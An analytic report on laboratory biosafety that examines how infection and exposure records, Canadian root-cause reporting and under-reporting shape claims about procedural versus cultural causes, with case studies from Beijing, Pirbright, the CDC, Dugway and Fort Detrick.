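| Generative | Safety is part of how everyone works | A technician stops a senior scientist's experiment, and the scientist thanks her |

A laboratory could get a perfect result on the European checklist whether it was on the calculative rung or any rung above it, so the evidence for the upper rungs has to come largely from observation and interviews.

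Critics object that the rungs are labels rather than measurements. The gap between reactive and calculative may not equal the gap between proactive and generative, so averages mean little. A laboratory that is proactive about reporting near misses (rung 4) but reactive about maintenance (rung 2) would average 3, "calculative", which describes neither. The ladder also implies that organisations climb one rung at a time, though a new director might well make a reactive laboratory proactive without a bureaucratic phase in between. A higher rung does not prove that a laboratory will have fewer infections, and there is even less evidence for that link than for one between survey scores and infections.

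To test whether the rungs measure anything consistently, two assessors could independently assign rungs to 20 laboratories using the same evidence. If most laboratories fall on the middle three rungs, two people guessing among those three would agree about a third of the time, so the assessors would need to agree much more often than that. A board that asks for a laboratory's rung should also ask whether anyone has run such a test.

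The ladder is more useful for starting a conversation. Hudson's group developed it partly for an oil company's programme to improve its culture, where staff could discuss where they thought they stood. If supervisors put their laboratory on the fourth rung and technicians put it on the second, the assessor can ask each group what event they had in mind.

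## What infection and exposure records show about causes

Researchers who collect reports of laboratory infections usually name procedural error as the main cause. In one well-known review, it accounts for 69.3% of infections. That figure comes from a very broad category and a few large outbreaks, so it does not show that laboratories mostly need better procedures or staff who follow them more closely, or that culture matters less.

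### Three collections of records

Blacksell and colleagues searched PubMed and three online databases for reports dated between January 2000 and September 2021. They found 94 usable reports, which described 309 infections with 51 pathogens and eight deaths. They also listed 16 pathogen escapes. Of the infections, 238 occurred in the United States. Nine online reports supplied 166 of the cases, more than all 85 journal articles together. The review did not count exposures that infected nobody as infections, so it cannot be used to estimate how often an exposure leads to illness.

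*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) collected 712 infections from 250 reports covering 2000 to 2024. Research laboratories had 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories, which test patients' samples, had 227 infections and five deaths. Needlestick injuries and poor use of protective equipment or containment were major risk factors in both. Research laboratories often reported inadequate decontamination, and clinical laboratories often reported poor handling of samples. The researchers add that most causes are unknown or under-reported. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier review, which listed only 13% of infections as "unknown" or "not stated", even though three people worked on both.

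In Canada, by contrast, licensed laboratories have reported exposure incidents involving pathogens of Risk Group 2 or higher to a national surveillance system since December 2015, whether or not anyone fell ill. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) analyses the reports for 2016 to 2022, and *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) analyses those for 2024.

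| Records | Source | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Blacksell and colleagues, 2000–2021 | 94 published reports | 309 infections, 8 deaths; 16 escapes |
| Dhawan and colleagues, 2000–2024 | 250 published reports | 712 infections |
| Balbontin and colleagues, 2016–2022 | Mandatory reports to the Canadian government | 361 exposure incidents affecting 781 people; 25 incidents with a confirmed or suspected infection |
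| Tran and colleagues, 2024 | Mandatory reports to the Canadian government | 71 exposure incidents affecting 132 people; 3 incidents with a confirmed or suspected infection |

Of the 361 Canadian incidents between 2016 and 2022, 336 (93%) involved no infection, so infection records alone would miss them. The proportion may be higher for the most dangerous pathogens. According to Cossins's *Dude, Where's My SARS?*, American laboratories that held them reported 639 accidental releases between 2004 and 2010 but only 11 infections. Infections are a small and unrepresentative sample of what goes wrong, because whether a release infects anyone depends on the dose, the pathogen and luck as well as on how people were working.

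### Behind the 69.3%

Blacksell and colleagues sorted 309 infections into eight causes and attributed about 214 of them to procedural errors. That category includes organizational failures, such as an employer not training people or a safety office buying the wrong masks, as well as individual acts, such as a technician sniffing culture dishes.

The reviewers also set a lower standard of proof for procedural errors than for most other categories. They required clear evidence to classify an infection as a needlestick, splash, spill, bite or broken vial, but a "suspected" breach was enough for a procedural error. Infections with an unclear cause could therefore be classified as procedural errors more easily than as anything else.

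The list also mixes two kinds of information. "Needlestick" and "splash" describe how the pathogen reached the person, while "procedural error" describes why. A technician who pricks her finger while recapping a used needle against the rules is recorded as a needlestick case, but if she swallows the same bacteria because she forgot to wash her hands after taking off her gloves, the cause is recorded as procedural error. Neither label shows whether her colleagues also break these rules.

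Half of the infections came from a single bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning. The reviewers attributed 150 of its 154 cases to procedural errors. The largest outbreak caused 109 cases across 38 American states, among students in teaching laboratories, employees of clinical laboratories and some of their children. Probably nobody established what each person did wrong, so the reviewers presumably made one judgement for the whole outbreak.

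The share changes a great deal with the cases that go into it:

| Cases included | Procedural errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All infections | 214 of 309 | 69% |
| Without *S.* Typhimurium | 64 of 155 | 41% |
| Without *S.* Typhimurium and *S. enteritidis* | 64 of 134 | 48% |

The last row leaves out another salmonella that caused 21 infections, all of which the reviewers attributed to spills. So the 41% is not the true figure either, and one sizeable outbreak can move the result by several points in either direction.

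Counting each incident once, however many people it infected, removes most of this problem. *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1974 to 2024 and attributed 38.3% of bacterial incidents and 18.0% of viral incidents to procedural errors. Across all types of pathogen, its figures work out to about 30% procedural errors, 33% accidents and 35% with no stated cause. Its categories differ from those of Blacksell and colleagues, and a spill by a hurried technician could be classified as either an accident or a procedural error. Such classification decisions and the unit of counting probably explain much of the difference between 69% and 30%.

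The choice of unit can greatly change the share of infections attributed to each cause. In 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, released *Brucella* bacteria and infected 10,528 people, reportedly because it had used expired disinfectant. Blacksell and colleagues classed this as an escape. Had they counted those people among the infections, procedural errors would have accounted for 99% of the total. Even that figure would not show whether someone misread a date or managers decided to use up old stock.

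The data on escapes have the same weakness. Blacksell and colleagues attributed ten of the 16 to procedural error and one to engineering, and gave no cause for five. In one of the ten, staff moving laboratories at the US National Institutes of Health in 2014 found forgotten smallpox samples in a cold store. Nobody made a mistake that day, and the reviewers trace the problem to weak inventories and institutional knowledge lost over the years, which sounds more like a cultural failure than a procedural one.

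*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a later review, also changes the figure. It describes the 309 infections as incidents that include escapes, and attributes the 69.3% to errors "by laboratory personnel", although the original category covered the employer's failures too. Readers of the review could easily conclude from it that staff cause most accidents in high-containment laboratories.

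### Few cases from high containment

Only 42 of the 309 infections clearly involved the more dangerous pathogens, 39 in Risk Group 3 and three in Risk Group 4. Another 12 fell between Risk Groups 2 and 3. With so few cases, the review provides very little evidence about causes in BSL-3 laboratories and almost none about causes in BSL-4 laboratories.

Even those 42 people may not have worked in high containment, because the risk group describes the microbe, not the room. In Canada in 2024, Risk Group 3 pathogens made up 27 of the 75 pathogens and toxins identified in exposure incidents (36%), but only 71 of the 1,052 licences (7%) were for Risk Group 3. In many of the incidents, staff had opened or examined culture plates on an open bench without knowing that the plates contained something more dangerous than usual. A hospital technician who finds *Brucella* in a patient's blood sample this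 way has had a Risk Group 3 exposure in what is probably a BSL-2 laboratory. An assessor could learn from this incident how hospitals handle unidentified samples, but would learn little about a BSL-3 research suite.

BSL-3 laboratories range from diagnostic laboratories in small hospitals to large research sites that may experiment on wild animals, according to Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches*. A single accident rate for BSL-3 would average over very different kinds of work.

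Canada recorded no Risk Group 4 exposures in 2024, but it had only two Risk Group 4 licences. At the national average of 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences, two licences would produce an incident about once every seven years, so a year without one does not show that these laboratories are safer than average. Similarly, the July to September 2020 incident summary from NEIDL (2021), Boston University's high-containment research centre, reads in full "NO INCIDENTS", but three months without an incident is weak evidence of a site's safety.

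In *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,126 incidents, of which 81 killed someone and 148 led to outbreaks of five or more cases. The odds of a death were about 32 times as high for Risk Group 4 pathogens as for the comparison group. Incidents at higher-containment facilities were less likely to have serious consequences. These results help in judging how serious an accident might become, but they do not show that higher-containment facilities have fewer accidents, because the data include only places and times where one happened.

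The researchers' variables were pathogen, job, procedure, facility and region. None measures culture, presumably because accident reports seldom mention it. In *Modeling the risk of inadvertent laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Dhawan, Pan-gnum and colleagues (2025) used similar variables for 487 incidents and found that students were associated with about four times the odds of a larger outbreak. A student outbreak might come from poor supervision, a crowded classroom or a strain that spreads easily, and only poor supervision would be a cultural failure.

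### Canada's root-cause form

Canadian laboratories have to investigate each exposure and send the government a follow-up report naming one or more root causes, chosen from six main categories and "other". These reports should be better evidence than a reviewer's reading of old articles, because the person filling in the form can question the people involved. But two of the main categories overlap, and neither separates culture from procedure.

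"Human factors" covers both errors and violations, which need different remedies. Balbontin and colleagues explain that it also includes decisions by other people, such as managers who allow too little time to do a job safely. One laboratory might tick "human factors" because a technician dropped a tube, and another because its director had doubled the workload. The second laboratory would have identified a cultural failure, but readers of the published totals could not distinguish it from the dropped tube.

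A laboratory can choose "SOP" (standard operating procedure) as the cause when staff had no written instructions for a task, followed instructions that were wrong for it, or did not follow the instructions correctly. A technician who departs from a sound procedure therefore fits both "SOP" and "human factors", and the choice may depend on who fills in the form.

Even analysts of the data interpret the SOP category differently. *Laboratory exposure to human pathogens and toxins, Canada 2020*, the system's report for that year, describes it as non-compliance with procedures. Balbontin and colleagues noticed that SOP citations had become less common over the years and suggested that laboratories had improved poor or missing documents. If the category mostly counts people who ignored good documents, better documents would not explain the decline. It could instead reflect better compliance, or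 laboratories recording the same behaviour under "human factors".

There is some evidence for the last possibility. In March 2018, the government added questions with specific examples of human factors to the form. Human factors rose from 9% of citations in 2016 and 13% in 2017 to 22% in 2018, while SOPs fell from 36% in 2017 to 22%. The new questions are a more likely explanation for the rise than a sudden increase in staff error.

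"Management and oversight" is the category closest to culture. It covers inadequate supervision, a lack of audits and poor risk assessment, and laboratories cited it in 20 of the 71 incidents in 2024. Laboratories may be reluctant to choose it, since the person completing the form would often be criticising their own managers. It also leaves out practices that colleagues tolerate without a supervisor's knowledge.

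Most incidents had more than one cause, with an average of 2.35 in 2024. A shortcut together with poor supervision suggests a cultural failure much more strongly than a shortcut alone. But the published tables give only the total for each cause, so anywhere from none to all of the 20 incidents in which laboratories blamed management could also have involved human factors. The government could publish which causes occurred together without collecting any new data.

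### Comparing 62% with 21%

Tran and colleagues report human factors as a root cause of 62% of incidents in 2024, and Balbontin and colleagues report 21% for 2016 to 2022. The percentages have different denominators, so they are not evidence that human failings tripled.

Laboratories cited human factors in 44 of 71 incidents in 2024 (62%), up from 183 of 361 (51%) in the earlier period. As a share of all causes cited, human factors rose from 21% (183 of 863) to 26% (44 of 167).

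Even that increase happened partly before the form changed. The table shows the share of incidents in which laboratories cited each cause. The shares are calculated from the published counts and leave out 2018, when both the old and new forms were in use. The calculation assumes that no incident is counted twice under the same cause.

| Root cause | 2016–2017 (85 incidents) | 2019–2022 (183 incidents) | 2024 (71 incidents) |
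|---|---|---|---|
| Human factors | 25% | 60% | 62% |
| SOP | 78% | 50% | 38% |
| Equipment | 21% | 35% | 34% |
| Training | 18% | 27% | 32% |
| Management and oversight | 21% | 29% | 28% |
| Communication | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| Other | 36% | 14% | 15% |

The figure for human factors has hardly changed since then. An assessor comparing one laboratory with the national pattern should use only reports from after March 2018 and should divide by incidents rather than by citations, because human factors' share of citations falls when investigators become more thorough and name more causes. If a laboratory cites human factors in every incident and begins to cite two other causes each time instead of one, that share drops from 50% to 33% even though nothing about its staff has changed.

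Reporters' own descriptions of incidents may be more useful than the boxes they tick. Tran and colleagues analysed the wording of 70 reports from 2024. "Gloves" was the only common word that appeared for every type of incident, mostly in statements that people were wearing them. Reporters usually mentioned an autoclave, a machine that sterilises waste with steam, to confirm that staff had used it. They evidently use the descriptions partly to show that they followed the rules. Workers used masks and eye protection less consistently, which partly explains some of the exposures.

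Exposures on an open bench also occurred repeatedly. Tran and colleagues recommend more use of safety cabinets when staff handle cultures, but acknowledge that this may not be current common practice. The Canadian data contain little else about laboratory culture. If most laboratories open plates on the bench and their procedures allow it, the procedures need to change, but if staff do it against the procedures, the laboratory has a cultural problem. The records would list either case as a procedure-related incident.

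### High and low reporting rates

In 2024, government public health laboratories in Canada reported 261.9 exposure incidents per 1,000 licences, about 23 times the 11.5 that private companies reported.

| Sector | Licences | Exposure incidents | Incidents per 1,000 licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 42 | 11 | 261.9 |
| Veterinary and animal health | 17 | 3 | 176.5 |
| Hospital | 166 | 26 | 156.6 |
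| Academic | 221 | 24 | 108.6 |
| Other government | 48 | 1 | 20.8 |
| Private industry | 523 | 6 | 11.5 |

The gap is too large to be chance. Because the numbers are small, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 130 to 470 for public health laboratories and from about 4 to 25 for private companies, but the ranges do not overlap. The pattern is similar in the averages for 2016 to 2023, which were 165.3 for public health laboratories and again 11.5 for private companies.

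Public health laboratories may be more dangerous places to work. They may also do more work per licence, or a different kind, such as testing samples with unknown contents, or their staff may report small incidents that a company would ignore. The data cannot distinguish among these explanations because the government does not collect the number of people who work under each licence or the hours they spend with pathogens. If the average public health licence covered 100 people and the average private one covered ten, the rates would be 2.6 and 1.15 per 1,000 people, a little over a twofold difference. If public health staff were also twice as likely to report an incident, the difference would almost disappear.

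For the same reason, it is hard to know who is most at risk. Technicians were 76.5% of the people affected in 2024, but nobody knows what share of laboratory workers they are. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) described nine incidents that led to infections and found that most of the people affected were well educated and had years of experience. This might mean that experienced people grow careless, but it might equally mean that most people who handle pathogens are experienced.

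Some details in the records may reflect how openly laboratories report incidents. Private companies reported an average of four affected people per incident, compared with two in public health laboratories. Tran and colleagues suggest that more people may have been working on the task or nearby. Companies may also report mainly the incidents that too many people saw to ignore. They reported only six incidents, however, so a single large one could account for the average. Academic laboratories reported 24 incidents but only 19 affected people. An exposure incident by definition involves at least one person, so some of the records must be incomplete.

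A high incident count can mean that a laboratory is dangerous or that its staff report openly, and the severity of the incidents can help an assessor tell which. Between 2016 and 2022, Canadian laboratories rated 304 exposures as negligible or minor and 45 as moderate or major, a ratio of about seven to one. Serious exposures are harder to hide because the person usually needs treatment. A laboratory that reports two moderate incidents and one minor one therefore probably had about a dozen minor incidents that went unreported. A laboratory that reports two moderate incidents and 30 minor ones has a total about ten times as high, but it is probably the better place to work. The comparison is rough because reporters rate severity themselves and the totals for one laboratory are small.

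Reporting delay is another clue, and it depends less on how dangerous the work is. The median time between a Canadian incident and its report fell from 16 days in 2016 to five in 2024. Tran and colleagues credit the government's efforts to explain the reporting system, and those efforts may also have led to more reports. Reported exposures rose from 65 in 2023 to 71 in 2024, but reporting was also improving, so nobody can tell whether laboratories became less safe. The rise from 42 incidents in 2017 to 93 in 2018 is just as ambiguous.

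### Incidents that nobody records

An incident can be missing from a national record because nobody noticed it, because the person who noticed it did not report it, or because the institution did not pass the report on. Manheim investigated the last two reasons in *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, which surveyed members of a mailing list for biosafety professionals in January 2020. Sixty biosafety officers completed the survey, 41 of whom were responsible for at least one BSL-3 laboratory.

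Of the 60 officers, 63% said that reports usually did not leave the institution, which suggests that many incidents are not known outside it. Near misses are even less likely to be reported externally, since 49 officers said that reporting them was only an internal policy or good practice, and just two said that it was a legal requirement.

Most of the officers (82%) believed that workers knew reporting protected their own health, and the same share saw obstacles to reporting. Of the 49 who saw obstacles, 29 mentioned loss of funding, 25 loss of a job, 25 the difficulty of reporting and 24 social pressure. These are the officers' impressions, and technicians might have ranked the obstacles differently.

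No respondent listed a BSL-4 laboratory, so the survey has no data on them. Manheim doubts that their rarity fully explains this, because their biosafety officers are unusually active on the mailing list. Seven people left the question blank, including the only two who oversaw more than 100 people in BSL-3 laboratories. Manheim considers it plausible that some did so on purpose, since there are so few BSL-4 sites that an answer could identify the respondent. The response rate was only about 8.7%, and Manheim suspects that the laboratories with the most relaxed policies were the least likely to have an officer who would reply. The survey therefore probably understates the problem.

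One officer guessed that staff reported far fewer than 5% of near misses in general, but perhaps more than 95% of those involving the pathogens the government regulates most strictly. If this one person's estimate is roughly right, two groups in the same institution could have the same number of near misses but differ nearly twentyfold in how many they report. That difference is almost as large as the gap between Canada's public health laboratories and its private companies.

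Direct measurements show less extreme but still substantial under-reporting. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* compared workers' questionnaire answers with official accident reports at a Brazilian research institute. Workers had never officially reported 13 of 29 accidents (45%). In *Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya*, 63% of laboratory staff who had experienced an incident said they had reported it.

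The Kenyan study also found that staff were more likely to report injuries from needles and other sharp objects, with odds about three times as high as for other incidents. Such selective reporting distorts the apparent causes of incidents as well as their total number. If a laboratory had 100 needle injuries and 100 spills, and staff reported 80 of the injuries, odds three times lower would mean they reported about 57 of the spills. Needles would then account for 58% of the logged incidents, but only half of those that occurred. Staff may well be least likely to report breaches that leave no wound, such as skipping a mask, which are the ones an assessor of safety culture most wants to know about.

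In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, 45% of the 232 hospital nurses who had not reported exposures said that fear of blame or of seeming careless had weighed heavily. But when asked for the single most important reason, the largest group (14%) chose a long or complicated reporting process, while 12.5% chose fear of blame and another 12.5% chose not knowing how to report. An empty log can therefore result from staff fearing their manager or from a bad form, and it would be unfair to blame the manager without asking staff.

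Rules about which incidents must be reported also differ. According to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the US programme for the most dangerous pathogens does not require a report of a spill in a BSL-3 laboratory if it happened inside a safety cabinet or the worker wore full protection, including a powered respirator. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required reports of all spills, but only when the pathogen contains recombinant DNA. The *Bulletin* considers the first rule more reasonable, since nobody was exposed. The NIH rule is more useful for studying safety culture, because spills contained by the cabinet happen more often than exposures and may come from the same habits. The NIH received no reports of BSL-4 incidents from 2004 to 2017, but its records cover only work with recombinant pathogens.

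Audits catch some of the missing reports. Canadian inspectors compare a laboratory's internal incident log with its reports to the government, so they can find incidents that managers recorded but did not pass on. To find incidents that a technician never mentioned, an assessor needs confidential interviews or a questionnaire that asks staff how many incidents they had in the past year and how many they reported, as the Brazilian and Kenyan researchers did.

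There is no reliable rate for infections either. *Laboratory Areas*, a guide from the International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID), cites an estimate of one to five infections a year per 1,000 American laboratory employees but says the current rate is unknown. It adds that nobody can identify the source or the breach in about half of infections.

### Coding that would separate culture from procedure

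Better categories would not recover incidents that nobody reported, but they would make the reported ones far more informative. An investigator should record how the pathogen reached the person separately from why it did, and should answer a few questions that existing forms omit or combine:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How did the exposure happen? | Needle, splash, inhalation, bite, other, unknown |
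| Did a written procedure cover the task, and was it right for it? | Yes; no procedure; wrong procedure |
| Could staff follow it with the time and equipment they had? | Yes, no, unknown |
| Did the person follow it? | Yes; no, by mistake; no, knowingly; unknown |
| How often had colleagues done the same thing in the past three months? | Never, sometimes, usually, unknown |
| Had a supervisor known about it, and what did the supervisor do? | Did not know; acted; did nothing; unknown |
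| How strong is the evidence? | Established, suspected, unknown |

An incident is a procedural failure if the procedure was missing, wrong or unworkable. It is a cultural failure if colleagues usually acted the same way as the person involved and a supervisor knew and did nothing. If both apply, the coder should record both. If the procedure was sound and nobody else acted that way, the cause is probably one person's error or violation, or faulty equipment. If the cause is unknown, the coder should record it as unknown rather than assign it to the broadest category.

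If a technician opens a dangerous culture on an open bench, and the laboratory's manual allows this for unidentified samples, the incident is a procedural failure. If the manual requires a cabinet but the only one is always occupied, the procedure is unworkable, and if a supervisor has known this for a year, there is also a failure of safety culture. If the cabinet was free and everyone else used it, the incident is neither a procedural failure nor a cultural one. Any of these cases could appear on Canada's form as "SOP" or "human factors".

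Two people should code the same incidents independently, because the questions about colleagues and supervisors leave room for judgement. Their agreement needs a correction for chance, and the usual one is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 30 of 100 incidents cultural and 70 not, and they agree on 80. By chance alone, they would agree on about 58 (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. That is only moderate agreement, and it would be a reason to rewrite the questions before publishing any percentages.

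The laboratory should also record how many people work with pathogens and for roughly how many hours, so that it can calculate a meaningful incident rate. Somebody other than the supervisor should privately ask colleagues how common the behaviour was, because a supervisor who overlooked a shortcut for a year is unlikely to report having done nothing about it.

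## What accident investigations found about culture and procedure

Accident investigators can establish who knew about a problem, for how long, and what they did about it, which incident forms seldom record. Official reports on four accidents, in Beijing, Pirbright, Atlanta and Utah, contain enough detail to code each accident as both a procedural and a cultural failure. The public record is much thinner for three later cases at US laboratories with BSL-4 suites, and for two of them it consists mostly of allegations.

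In the table, "established" means that investigators documented the failure, and "suspected" that the evidence points to it but leaves a gap.

| Case | Procedural failure | Cultural failure |
|---|---|---|
| SARS infections, Beijing, 2004 | Established | Suspected |
| Foot-and-mouth escape, Pirbright, 2007 | Established | Established |
| Possible anthrax exposures, CDC, 2014 | Established | Suspected |
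| Live anthrax shipments, Dugway, 2015 | Established | Established, but not as the cause |
| Suspension of the Army's institute, Fort Detrick, 2019 | Established | Suspected |
| Stand-down of the NIH facility, Fort Detrick, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Allegations about Rocky Mountain Laboratories, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

### Beijing, 2004

SARS killed 193 people in Beijing in 2003 and returned the next spring, most likely from a laboratory. In *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006) describe 11 cases that began at the National Institute of Virology. A postgraduate student there fell ill on 25 March. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people.

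Neither the student nor a colleague who fell ill in April is known to have worked with live SARS virus. They shared a general laboratory for diarrhoea viruses, where staff used SARS virus that the institute had supposedly killed in its BSL-3 laboratory by mixing it with two detergents and keeping it on ice for 30 minutes. Nobody had tested whether this method worked or checked each batch.

In early May, the World Health Organization (WHO) thought a single procedural error was unlikely to explain both infections, according to CIDRAP's *Ill Chinese lab workers didn't handle SARS virus*. By July, it considered the untested virus the most likely cause, but said that other causes remained possible and that it had not received all the details, according to a statement reprinted in Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004).

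The untested method is a clear procedural failure. On culture, Liang and colleagues blame poor management and rule-breaking by laboratory workers, but they do not say which rules were broken or by how many people. The lead author was a senior official in Beijing's health bureau, so this was an insider's judgement.

The better evidence is that two other people from the same laboratory had a SARS-like illness in early February, about seven weeks before the student did, and tests later found SARS antibodies in both. Laboratory workers in Singapore and Taiwan had caught SARS in the preceding months, so the institute had good reason to be alert. Jia (2004) reports that investigators criticised the institute's parent body, the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, for not reporting staff illnesses immediately, and that five officials lost their jobs. It is unclear whether the two workers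 told their managers in February. The failure was cultural if managers knew and did nothing, but it may have been a gap in training if the workers saw no reason to mention a fever.

### Pirbright, 2007

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out among cattle on two farms near Pirbright in southern England. The strain was not thought to be circulating in nature, but the Institute for Animal Health, a largely government-funded laboratory, and Merial, a vaccine company, were both using it at the Pirbright site. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) describes what an expert group found within weeks of the outbreak.

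Both organisations disinfected their liquid waste and sent it through shared drains to a plant that treated it with caustic soda. Because the waste could still contain live virus, Defra, the government department that licensed the site, counted the drains as part of the containment. A survey for HSE found misaligned joints, corrosion and tree roots in the pipes. Spratt's group thought it most likely that virus leaked into the soil or overflowed from a manhole during heavy rain, and that contractors' lorries then carried it towards the first farm. They stressed that there was no clear evidence of virus in the drains or the soil, and they could not say with confidence which organisation it came from.

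The procedural failure was that Merial treated its waste with citric acid, which nobody had validated for the sludge of dead cells left over from making vaccine. The group calculated that even if the acid killed 99.99% of the virus in the sludge, two batches would have sent about a billion infectious units into the drains. Merial's site director agreed that some live virus very probably entered them. The biological safety officer at the institute, which ran the treatment plant, did not know this.

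The cultural failure was in how managers dealt with the drains. Letters about replacing them went back to 2003, and the same safety officer spent four years trying to get the money to do it. The institute, Merial, Defra and a research council discussed the cost, the specification, Merial's share of the responsibility and the planned rebuilding of the site. The group found a "lack of urgency and ownership of risk" at all levels. It suggested that nearly 50 years without an outbreak around Pirbright may have made people complacent.

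The group found that the staff handling the virus knew the safety procedures thoroughly and reported minor accidents, apparently without recrimination. An assessor who studied only these staff would probably have judged the culture healthy. But HSE found weaknesses elsewhere on the site, and its chief executive, quoted by The Scientist (2007), criticised poor control of the movement of people and vehicles.

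### CDC's anthrax laboratory, 2014

On 5 June 2014, a scientist at CDC in Atlanta treated eight dangerous bacteria, including *Bacillus anthracis*, which causes anthrax, with chemicals to see whether a new machine could identify them. The method came from another CDC laboratory, which had used it on *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, the anthrax bacterium forms spores that are hard to kill. The scientist put some of the treated material on culture plates, saw no growth after 24 hours and moved the rest out of the BSL-3 laboratory, whereas the other laboratory waited 48 hours.

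CDC discovered the mistake only because an autoclave door was hard to open, which led the scientist to put the plates back in the incubator instead of sterilising them and throwing them away. A week later, a colleague found anthrax growing on one. Nobody fell ill, and CDC (2014) concluded that exposure was extremely unlikely, though not impossible.

The incident was a procedural failure on almost any definition. CDC called the lack of an approved, written study plan the "overriding factor". The laboratory's written procedure for checking that samples were dead covered only DNA preparations, but this was a protein preparation. The supervisor had also told a relatively new scientist to use dangerous strains when harmless ones would have been adequate.

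The same laboratory had sent live anthrax to two outside laboratories in 2006, believing it was dead. It then added new checks, but only for DNA, the material involved in that accident. CDC knew of four comparable incidents across the agency in the previous decade. Such a narrow fix may reflect a poor safety culture or just a narrowly written rule. CDC did not report how many of the laboratory's other experiments had gone ahead without an approved plan, which would have helped show which explanation was right.

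Two other details point more clearly to culture. CDC couldn't rely on its door records to work out who might have been exposed, because staff habitually followed colleagues through secure doors without swiping their own cards. CDC's leaders also learned of the H5N1 contamination from earlier that year only as they were finishing the anthrax report, a delay CDC later attributed partly to staff not understanding what they had to report. A separate inspection by the US Department of Agriculture found expired disinfectant and dangerous germs carried in Ziploc bags (Stobbe, 2014, *Second probe details more CDC anthrax lab problems*).

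### Dugway, 2015

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, killed anthrax spores with gamma radiation and supplied them to laboratories developing tests and treatments. On 22 May 2015, a private company told CDC that its sample from Dugway contained live spores. Dugway had certified 86 lots as dead since 2004. Staff retested the 33 lots it still had by a new method and found live spores in 17. Samples from those 17 lots had gone to 194 laboratories, in every US state and nine other countries.

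A Pentagon review in July blamed the poor design of the procedures used to kill and test the spores. The reviewers wrote that staff "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly", according to Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015). In December, however, the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) described a "culture of complacency" dating from at least 2008. Leaders had repeatedly failed to investigate mishaps, blamed outsiders or played incidents down to their superiors. Some staff had manipulated or carelessly filled in the certificates declaring that spores were dead. The investigators named 12 people the Army should consider holding accountable.

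The July reviewers had 30 days to examine safety practices, while the Army team spent several months investigating who was responsible. This helps explain why the Army team found more fault with individuals. But the findings differ in substance too, because staff who altered certificates were not following their protocols. The Army team also took surface samples at Dugway and found contamination outside the safety equipment in one laboratory. CDC inspected again and suspended all of Dugway's work with select agents.

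Even so, the Army's investigators found no single failure directly responsible for the shipments, and could not say that better conduct would have prevented them. Scientists knew too little about how much radiation is needed to kill the spores, and damaged spores may be able to repair themselves. The flawed procedures and the complacency are both well documented, but a conscientious laboratory using the same procedures might have shipped live anthrax too.

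### Three cases with less public evidence

In July 2019, CDC suspended the registration of the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick, Maryland, so it could no longer work with select agents such as Ebola virus. Army Times (2019) traced the problems to a May 2018 incident at the base's steam sterilisation plant. Internal emails from USAMRIID (2018), later released by CDC under freedom-of-information law, show that federal inspectors arranged to visit that month. *Fort Detrick lab shut down after failed safety inspection; research halted* (Mongilio, 2019) reports that inspectors found problems with standard operating procedures in the BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in June 2019, but that no pathogens had escaped authorised areas.

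An institute spokeswoman, quoted by Fox News, acknowledged that staff had not followed local procedures, that recertification training was lacking and that the wastewater system did not meet standards. CDC documents obtained by ABC7, a Washington television station, list several violations involving infected monkeys, some of which CDC called serious. This evidence is enough to classify the case as a procedural failure. A cultural failure is also plausible, because lapses in training take time to develop and research at Fort Detrick had already stopped once after an inspection, in 2009. But no public document shows how many people ignored the procedures or whether their supervisors knew.

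The Integrated Research Facility, also at Fort Detrick, belongs to NIH. The US health department stopped its work on 29 April 2025 in what it called a safety stand-down. *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations* (Schemmel, 2025) cites an official who confirmed the pause, but its claim of repeated earlier incidents came from an unnamed source. The most serious claim is that a contract researcher deliberately damaged a colleague's protective equipment after a personal dispute, which the Office of Rep. Elfreth, a Maryland congresswoman, describes as an allegation. No public investigation report has settled the matter, and in March 2026 the Office of Sen. Van Hollen (2026) was still asking the government about the facility's status.

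Sabotage by one angry person would not in itself be a failure of procedure or culture, but how people responded afterwards is a question of culture. According to The Blaze, a conservative outlet, NIH's director claimed that he learned only weeks later about damage done in early March. Colleagues may have kept quiet, or a manager may have dealt with it locally. Dated messages between the laboratory and NIH could show which.

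Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana is another NIH site with BSL-4 suites. In June 2026, federal prosecutors charged two of its virologists with smuggling samples of mpox virus into the country (Bolton, 2026, *Rocky Mountain Laboratories researchers charged with smuggling Mpox virus into the U.S*). Scientists interviewed for *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them* (Houghton and Allen, 2026) said that the samples were inactivated and harmless, and that the arrests were part of a campaign of harassment.

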